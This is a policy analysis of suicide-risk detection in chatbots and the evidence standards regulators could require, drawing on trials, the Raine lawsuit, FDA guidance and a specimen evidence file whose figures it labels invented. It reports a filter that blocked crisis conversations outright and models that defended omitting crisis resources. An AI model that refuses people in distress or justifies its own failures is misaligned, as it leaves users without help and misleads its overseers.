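Some evidence suggests that mild actions that raise the subject of suicide don't put the idea into someone's head, which is a common worry. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (Crawford, Thana and colleagues, 2011) randomized 443 patients with signs of depression in four British general practices to questions about suicidal thoughts or questions about health and lifestyle. Two weeks later, patients who had been asked about suicide were no more likely to feel that life wasn't worth living (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.18). A banner is less personal than a question, so it probably doesn't plant the idea either. The trial didn't examine irritation, embarrassment or the effect of seeing the same message repeatedly, which are more likely harms of a banner shown in error.

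Alerts to parents could do more damage. A teenager may have to explain a short story about suicide to an angry parent, or may have been using the chatbot to talk about that parent. OpenAI accepted in advance that its system would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and judged that "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. It also acknowledges that a notification to a trusted contact may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. It did not estimate how often either would happen, so outsiders can't check its judgement against the rule.

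An automatic block can harm the people it is supposed to protect. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 chatbot models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. One model, as its provider served it, returned no reply in 7.5% of them. Its filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as successes would include these missing replies.

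The threshold rule also leaves out a harm caused by having a policy at all. Fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold already keeps some people from calling helplines. If users learn that a chatbot may call the police, some suicidal users will stop telling it about their thoughts. If 1,000 suicidal users speak openly, a classifier that flags 90% of them flags 900. If a fifth start to hide their thoughts, it flags at most 720, and the chatbot can no longer respond to what the 200 who hide them would have told it. This harm falls on suicidal users whom the police never visited, so counting false flags wouldn't reveal it.

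### When detection leads to nothing

Adam Raine's parents make this kind of failure central to their case against OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company's moderation system scored every message and image their son sent. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with scores above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although the company could do so and already blocked requests for copyrighted text automatically.

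If these allegations are true, the main fault was in how OpenAI had set up its response to flags, and a more sensitive classifier would not have fixed it. But the complaint also alleges that on the day he died, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations and the system scored it 0% for self-harm. The earlier messages made the danger clear, but a classifier that scores each image separately cannot use them.

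The complaint quotes OpenAI's documentation as claiming an accuracy of up to 99.8% for self-harm content. Neither that figure nor a score of 90% is the probability that the user was suicidal. Even so, the rising number of flags from one user contained information that no single score did. A rule that sent an account to a human reviewer after, say, ten flags in a week would have been crude but easy to implement.

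OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law, its court filing says the teenager told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he violated its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

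Disguise could explain why a chatbot accepted a request it should have refused. It explains the alleged scores above 90% less well, because the classifier evidently recognized self-harm content in those messages. OpenAI could answer that the classifier detects the topic of self-harm, which would also appear in a novelist's messages, and that more than 100 suggestions to seek help were the right response. The dispute is then about whether suggestions were enough for a user the system had flagged hundreds of times.

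The plaintiffs assume that OpenAI should have ended the conversations. They object that in May 2024 the company replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to give users space to feel "heard and understood". Many clinicians would object to the refusal. Rein and colleagues consider it the wrong response to someone in crisis, and cite evidence that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. It might have been better for the chatbot to keep talking with him, refuse anything dangerous and bring in another person.

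In early 2026, a court coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI.

### Recognizing a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench*, published in October 2026, the same month as Nix's report in *TIME*, measured how often chatbots recognize a crisis but don't give the user the right resources. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and revised a checklist for each conversation, with items such as naming the user's distress or a particular crisis service. Three LLM judges then decided by majority vote which items each reply satisfied. Cohen's kappa between this panel and individual clinicians averaged 0.73.

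The 25 models satisfied every item about recognizing the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) they missed at least one item about resources. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst. The median model satisfied 82.5% of the recognition items, but Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only 20.2%.

The 35.3% includes conversations in which the user did get a referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed item and found that the models offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. In the other 5.5%, they never offered a route to help. If that holds for all 12,824, the models offered none in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognized the crisis. In most of the conversations with a referral and a missed item, the referral was incomplete or too general,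 for instance because the reply left out a safety step that the clinician wanted. In 21% of the longer conversations among the 200, an earlier reply included a route to help but the final one did not.

Two per cent would still be a lot of people on a large service. A banner that depends on a separate classifier could reach many of them, but it would do little for the more common weakness, de-escalation, because calming someone down takes a conversation. The median model satisfied 46% of the de-escalation items, and the best model satisfied 75%.

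Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to give the missing help. They showed each of 22 models its own reply, which had missed a checklist item, beside a reply that satisfied the item, and asked which was better. Then they revealed the item and asked which reply satisfied it. In cases accounting for 85% of the lost marks, the models could identify the right reply once they knew the item but hadn't preferred it before. When the item concerned resources, 39% of their explanations argued that leaving them out had been correct. A model's explanation may not reflect why it wrote the original reply. The clinicians' checklists may also require too much in some cases, since longer replies tended to score higher and scores were only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgement.

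### Evidence that acting on a flag helps

In *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested an intervention similar to the chatbot banner on Koko, an online mental-health service that has since helped Anthropic develop its crisis guidance. A classifier identified users whose posts suggested a crisis. One group got a standard referral to crisis services. The other also got a short automated exchange about what might keep them from using those services, such as fear of what would happen on the call. When asked later, the second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service.

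That result is useful to an operator because it shows that the response to a flag can change what users do. But the classifier had flagged both groups, so the trial can't show whether a flag followed by an ordinary referral is better than no flag. The trial also measured service use, as reported by the users who answered the follow-up, which doesn't establish that they were safer.

In the ED-SAFE study, Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*) tracked suicide attempts among 1,376 adult patients at eight American emergency departments, all of whom had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. The departments went through three phases: usual care, then screening of all patients, then screening plus a second assessment by a physician, written resources and a series of phone calls after discharge.

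| Phase | Patients followed | Attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% |
| Universal screening | 377 | 21.5% |
| Screening plus intervention | 502 | 18.3% |

Screening alone made no meaningful difference to suicide attempts. *Improving Suicide Risk Screening and Detection in the Emergency Department* (Boudreaux, Camargo and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of visits at which staff detected suicide risk nearly doubled during the study, from 2.9% to 5.7%. Attempts fell noticeably only after the departments added the intervention. The fall of 4.6 percentage points is uncertain, with a simple 95% range from just below zero to almost ten points. The phases were also sequential and not randomized, so other changes in those years could have contributed. Still, an operator that doubled its classifier's sensitivity but kept a weak banner would be repeating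 the study's second phase, in which departments screened patients without the added intervention.

The closest large-scale parallel to a chatbot's risk classifier is REACH VET, a program of the US veterans' health service. Each month an algorithm uses health records to identify the 0.1% of patients at highest predicted risk at each facility, and a clinician reviews their care and contacts them. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide Risk Modeling Clinical Program* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) covered 173,313 patients. It compared changes among those identified with changes among patients just below the cut-off and among similar groups from before the program began. Patients in the program attended more outpatient appointments, were more likely to get a new safety plan, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and documented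 suicide attempts. The study found no significant effect on deaths by suicide.

That evaluation comes close to the kind of study that Seyedsalehi and Fazel want, although it did not randomize patients. It supports acting on an algorithm with a low PPV when a flag leads a clinician to pay attention to the patient. It is weak support for showing a banner, because REACH VET's patients already had doctors who knew them and a health system that could call them back.

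The US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel whose recommendations guide American primary care, found too little evidence to weigh the benefits of suicide-risk screening against its harms in people who show no signs of risk. It reached this conclusion in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) and *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023). The Task Force did not advise against suicide-risk screening, and the same documents recommend screening adults and adolescents aged 12 to 18 for depression. But a legislature that requires chatbots to detect suicidal users is relying on a benefit that the Task Force could not confirm for questionnaires in a doctor's office, where help is much closer.

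OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact relies on expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but contains no results for people who used the feature. Operators could run the missing studies without hiding the helpline from users in obvious danger, which would be unethical. They could randomize users between two versions of a banner, as the Koko researchers did with their referrals, or show the banner to a random half of the users who score just below the current threshold and would otherwise see nothing.

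A trial of whether users contact a helpline could be quick. Suppose 5% of users who see the ordinary banner contact one, and a better banner raises that share by 23%, as in the Koko trial, to 6.15%. An operator would need about 6,200 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By OpenAI's estimates, enough ChatGPT users for both groups showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent every couple of hours in 2025.

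Suicide attempts would be much harder to study. If 4% of flagged users attempt suicide within a year and a banner prevents a tenth of those attempts, the trial would need about 36,000 users in each group. A large operator could find that many users more easily than it could learn which of them attempted suicide, which would require following them up for a year or linking their accounts to health records, with their consent.

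## What a defensible standard of evidence would require

Medical researchers have checklists for reporting how accurate a test is, and others for judging whether a study's design has biased the result. Their designers had hospitals in mind, but most of the items apply to a user-risk classifier with little change.

### Checklists from medicine

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) lists what researchers should report when they test a diagnostic method. In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a version for tests that use AI, with 18 new or modified items chosen after consulting more than 240 people. Researchers who follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* state the intended use of the test, how they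 chose the participants, and who labelled the data and with what experience. They also report whether they set the threshold in advance or while exploring the data, and whether the labellers knew the test's results. They include a table comparing the test's results with the reference standard, and give confidence intervals.

TRIPOD+AI is a similar checklist for models that estimate the probability of a present or future condition. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to explain how they chose any threshold and to report performance separately for key groups of people. If the outcome is a matter of judgement, researchers should also describe the qualifications and demographics of the people who judged it. Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", and prefer to speak of evaluating a model. The ASQ supports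 their view, since its accuracy changed with the patients and the reference standard. Colorado's draft, by contrast, treats a method as either validated or not.

A complete report can still describe a bad study, so reviewers use other tools to judge bias. PROBAST+AI, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), is meant for regulators and manufacturers, among others. It has 18 questions for studies that evaluate a prediction model. One is whether the people in the data represent the people the model is for. Another concerns class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Developers may correct for this during training, but they should evaluate the model on uncorrected data.

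A third PROBAST+AI question is whether people determined the outcome without using the model's input data. Clinicians who label transcripts can't meet this condition, because the transcript is the classifier's input. This is a serious weakness if the operator claims to detect suicidal people, but it matters little if the operator claims only to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, which are in the text by definition.

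QUADAS is the usual tool for judging bias in studies of diagnostic tests. The latest version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), has reviewers start by describing the ideal trial for their question and then judge each accuracy estimate separately. In the ideal trial of a classifier meant to find suicidal users, an operator might invite a random sample of users, all of whom accept. A clinician who hasn't seen the flags would interview each one within a day, and the operator wouldn't change the threshold during the study. No operator could fully carry this out, but the description makes it easier to see where a real study falls short. Judging each estimate separately is useful too. The audit of Ash, for instance, provides a reasonable limit on the share of all conversations that end in failure, but a poor estimate of the share of true cases the classifier catches.

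Anthropic and OpenAI have published very little of what these checklists cover for the classifiers behind their crisis features. The missing items include the table of results, the size and source of the test data, how often labellers agreed, and results by age and language. A checklist alone wouldn't fix this. One STARD-AI checklist, filled in for a preprint, has blank entries for sample size, for error and fairness analysis, and for access to the study protocol. A regulator would need to read the answers, not just confirm that the form exists.

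### How the FDA handles an imperfect reference standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic tests for diseases that doctors can't always confirm. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition. The guidance isn't binding, but its four recommendations fit chatbots well:

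1. If a reference standard is available, researchers should use it to estimate sensitivity and specificity. For suicidal users, this would mean interviewing everyone in the study.
2. If it is available but impractical, they should use it on some of the participants and correct for verification bias. An operator could interview a random sample of flagged and unflagged users.
3. If none is available, an expert panel may be able to construct one. Clinicians could write rules for labelling transcripts, ideally before anybody collects the data.
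4. If nobody can construct one, researchers should report only how far the new test agrees with another method. They should call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", not sensitivity and specificity.

The fourth recommendation should apply whenever an LLM judge supplies the labels and no clinician has checked them. In the Ash audit, for example, the classifier flagged 456 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, a positive percent agreement of 57%. The FDA warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. It also advises against calculating a PPV when nobody knows which people have the condition.

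The FDA's definition also requires a reference standard to be independent of the result of the test under evaluation. This rule would prevent an operator from confirming its referrals with the classifier that issued them, which Colorado's draft could allow. The guidance also criticizes discrepant resolution, in which researchers recheck only the cases where two methods disagree. Byun and colleagues did something similar when they had a psychologist review the labels that differed from the models' outputs.

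### Planned changes and mental-health devices

An operator may update its classifier every few weeks, and a full study each time would be impractical. Makers of medical devices with AI have the same problem, which the FDA addresses with the predetermined change control plan, described in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorizes it, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Any change outside the plan still needs FDA review.

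A chatbot operator could write a similar plan. It might allow the operator to retrain the classifier on new slang and deploy the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed test is no more than three percentage points below the old version's. Adding a language or starting to alert parents would fall outside the plan and require a new study.

The FDA's rules don't currently cover most chatbots. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI for mental health, but only in products intended to diagnose or treat a condition. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. Members wanted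 pre-approval evidence of how often it missed signs of danger, and monitoring for declining performance after approval. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that study participants should resemble real patients.

The committee wanted more evidence for riskier uses, such as selling the chatbot without a prescription, and more still if the chatbot diagnosed people without a clinician. For children and adolescents it wanted a "much higher evidentiary bar", with large trials, and thought developers should design the product separately for each age group. The amount of evidence therefore depended on what the product would do and for whom, although the underlying technology was the same, and the same reasoning can apply to a flag.

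### A specimen evidence file

The table is an evidence file for an imaginary general-purpose chatbot with 2 million weekly users, whose operator wants to show a helpline banner. The figures are invented but consistent with one another. "Established" marks items that existing guidelines for medical tests or models already call for. "Inference" marks items that no such guideline requires in this form, and for which the case depends on problems particular to chatbots, such as very low base rates.

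| Item | Specimen entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and unit of analysis | A helpline banner for users aged 13 and over who write in English or Spanish; each unit is one user over one week | Intended use: established. Unit: inference |
| Case definition | The user currently wishes to be dead, thinks about suicide or plans it, judging by the week's messages; passive thoughts count | Established. Separate results for passive thoughts: inference |
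| Reference standard | Two clinicians read the whole week without seeing the flags, and a third settles disagreements; kappa is 0.74 | Established. Table of the clinicians' disagreements: inference |
| Accuracy at the deployed threshold | Sensitivity 80% (95% interval 72–87%); specificity 99.5% | Established |
| PPV at the live base rate | 20% (18–23%), at a base rate of 0.15% | PPV: established. Requirement to measure it on live traffic: inference |
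| Results by age group and language | Sensitivity for each group, from at least 200 true cases in each | Established. Minimum of 200: inference |
| Missed cases in unflagged traffic | 18 found among 60,000 unflagged users, or about 600 a week (350–940) | Method: established. Use in chatbots: inference |
| End-to-end failures | About 200 a week, or 7% of true cases (2–14%) | Inference, with the Ash audit as a precedent |
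| Re-test triggers | A new chatbot model, a new language, a new action, or a change of a quarter in the flag rate; otherwise once a year | Established for medical devices. These triggers: inference |
| Outcome evidence | A randomized comparison of two banners, measuring how many users contact a helpline | Established for treatments. Use for banners: inference |

The main figures come from two samples. The classifier flags 12,000 users a week. Clinicians review a random 1,000 of them and judge 200 to be true cases, which implies about 2,400 among all the flagged users. They also find 18 true cases in a sample of 60,000 of the 1,988,000 unflagged users, which implies that the classifier misses about 600. Its sensitivity is therefore about 2,400 out of 3,000, or 80%. If the chatbot itself gave crisis resources to 12 of the 18 missed users, the other six are failures of the whole system, which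 implies about 200 such failures a week.

The case definition limits what the operator may claim. This file supports the claim that the classifier detects expressions of suicidal thoughts, which is roughly what Oregon and Washington require. Because it has no interviews or questionnaires, it doesn't show that the classifier detects users who are suicidal.

The choice of unit also needs care because risk can build up over several chats. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft recognizes this by counting exchanges in several threads, or with several chatbot characters, as one continuous interaction. The same draft divides users into age groups that an operator could use for its results: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 and 17, 18 to 24, and over 25. (As worded, a user who has just turned 25 may not fit any of them.)

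The random samples alone can't provide results for small groups. If 5% of the true cases are in Spanish, clinicians would expect only about one of the 18 missed cases to be in Spanish. The operator would need to collect a separate set of Spanish conversations. If that set contained 200 true cases and the classifier's sensitivity were 80%, the margin of error for sensitivity would be about 5.5 percentage points. The operator would also need ordinary Spanish conversations to measure false alarms.

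The table includes no pass mark because a minimum sensitivity of, say, 80% would encourage operators to choose an easier case definition or leave out passive thoughts. A regulator could set a minimum later, once several operators had measured the same thing in the same way. Until then, publishing comparable figures would show whether an operator detects only half as many cases as its competitors.

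### More evidence for more intrusive actions

The more harm a mistaken action would do, the higher the probability an operator should require before taking it, and the stronger the evidence for the classifier should be. The next table grades the evidence requirements by action. This grading is an inference, though the FDA committee's reasoning about riskier products supports it.

| Action | Evidence about accuracy | Evidence about outcomes |
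|---|---|---|
| Permanent helpline link | None, because nothing is detected | None |
| Banner | A labelled test before launch, then an estimate of missed cases from live traffic | A comparison of banners after launch |
| Human review | The same, plus how many users not at risk have their chats read | How fast reviewers act and how often they are right |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | PPV after human review, separately for each age group | Follow-up with users and contacts, including after false alarms |
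| Call to the police | PPV clearly above the required probability, separately for explicit and vague messages | A controlled study showing that visits help |

The specimen file would justify showing a banner but not calling the police, even under the illustrative requirement of a 20% chance that the user is at risk. The positive predictive value averages 20%, but it could be as low as 18%, and it is presumably much lower for users who wrote something vague.

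A small number of reviews can show that a classifier meets the 20% PPV requirement. Suppose human reviewers confirm a small share of the flags, and independent clinicians check 50 of the confirmed flags and find 17 true cases. The PPV is then 34%, with a lower limit of about 22%, which is enough to meet the requirement. Showing that police visits do more good than harm would be far harder, and an operator without that evidence should not send police automatically, however good its classifier is.

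An operator can tolerate many false alarms when detection triggers a banner, but should still measure missed cases. Missed cases are the main way a banner fails, since a user who never sees it gets no benefit from it. The table therefore requires an estimate of missed cases for even the mildest action that depends on detection.

### Would the standard be too expensive?

Reviewing the 61,000 users in the specimen file's two samples, at five minutes each, would take one clinician about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of work. A company with 2 million weekly users can probably afford this, and it could reduce the number of reviews by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. At the FDA meeting, the head of a software company said that regulatory and financial hurdles already keep small digital-health companies from bringing products to market.

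The study would be impossible for a general-purpose chatbot with 20,000 weekly users, because the service would have only about 30 true cases a week. If clinicians read 3,000 unflagged accounts and found no missed cases, the classifier could still be missing about 20 users a week. A small operator could instead license a classifier that somebody else has tested, check the PPV on its own users, and pool its unflagged samples with those of other companies that use the same classifier. Miguel Amador of the health company Complear told the FDA committee that shared testing facilities and networks for real-world data are largely missing in the United States but emerging in the European Union.

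Some small operators could still gather this evidence. In an app for people in distress where 2% of users are true cases, missed cases would be about 13 times as common as in the specimen. Clinicians could find 18 of them by reading about 4,500 unflagged accounts, which would take 375 hours. Because this review takes the least time on services where users are most often at risk, exempting every small operator would be a mistake.

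Some companies would object that their products aren't medical. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, one of the researchers behind the Ash audit, urged the committee to affirm that well-designed wellness products can remain low-risk under existing guidance, without overly prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research center NCHR, replied in effect that users don't stay in one category, since a person with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis. Her point is stronger for crisis detection, because an operator whose classifier looks for suicidal users has already accepted that some of its users will be suicidal.

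### Privacy, evasion and delay

In the specimen, clinicians read a week of messages from 60,000 people in whom the classifier had detected no risk. Most of those people would probably object if they knew. Hanson's concerns about inferred health data apply to these reviews at least as much as to the classifier.

An operator could reduce the intrusion by having an LLM judge read the sample first. In Stamatis and colleagues' blinded review of 600 Ash conversations, the judge flagged 11, including all six true cases, so clinicians who read only those 11 would have found the same six. But six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, so clinicians would still have to read some conversations that the judge did not flag. The operator can also ask for consent, remove names, and let reviewers read the text only on its own secure computers. None of this fully answers the objection,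 because strangers would still read some private conversations.

Publishing the whole file might also help users evade detection, but a confidential audit would largely solve this problem. The operator would give the auditor the threshold before the test, so that the operator could not later choose one that made the results look better. The operator would then publish only the overall results and the method. Other researchers could not replicate the study, but they could at least see what the auditor had checked.

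The objection about delay is more serious, because people are at risk now. The specimen classifier correctly flags 2,400 users a week, and none of them would see a banner if the operator had to finish the file before showing any. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen made the opposite complaint to the FDA committee, that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

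Requiring evidence in stages would meet both concerns reasonably well. An operator could launch a banner after a labelled test, with a permanent helpline link for everyone in the meantime. It would then have perhaps six months to measure the PPV on live traffic and a year to estimate missed cases. The fourth tier of evidence in American education law works in a similar way. The operator would need this evidence before using the classifier to send alerts or call the police, since a false alarm can do harm immediately. The later stages may never happen, so permission to run the classifier on preliminary evidence should expire.

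### Who could check the evidence

Unlike outside researchers, a state attorney general can demand documents and impose penalties. But attorneys general employ few people who can assess a two-phase sample, and even the FDA may struggle. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor constantly changing products. Nicholas Jacobson, who led development of the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should do the continuous testing while the FDA audits their process. This arrangement is realistic, but an audit would miss errors in the labels unless the auditor also relabelled some of the conversations.

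Independent auditors could draw the random sample, hire the clinicians and calculate the results inside the chatbot operator's systems. Amador wanted independent bodies as well as manufacturers to monitor products after release, and the committee favored trials by independent investigators. If operators choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that finds many missed cases may lose customers, so it would be better for the regulator to assign auditors and charge the operators.

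Legal protection would give operators a reason to cooperate. Hanson wants policymakers to clarify safe harbors, the conditions that protect an operator from liability. But Abrams worried that a company could use official authorization as a defense against people its product had harmed. A narrow safe harbor could protect an operator from penalties for honestly reporting a low sensitivity, while leaving it liable if it knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

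Outsiders could also test the system themselves. Two speakers from MIT, Celi and Hilel, urged the FDA to require interfaces through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could simulate crises. These tests need no real user's data, and outsiders could repeat them after every update. Testers might have quickly found that normal blood-test results made ChatGPT Health's banner disappear. But simulated crises can't be used to measure the PPV or the rate of missed cases, because both depend on what real users write.

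Open benchmarks are the easiest check to run and to misuse. Anyone can run VERA-MH on a chatbot, but it tests the chatbot's replies, not a separate classifier, and its developers are still changing it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* warns against VERA-MH being "misused as a comprehensive certification" and calls for outside validation of newer versions. An operator could reasonably include a benchmark score in its evidence file as a check on the chatbot's replies. A regulator that accepted the score in place of the file would be certifying how the chatbot treats simulated users without knowing how many real users at risk its classifier misses.
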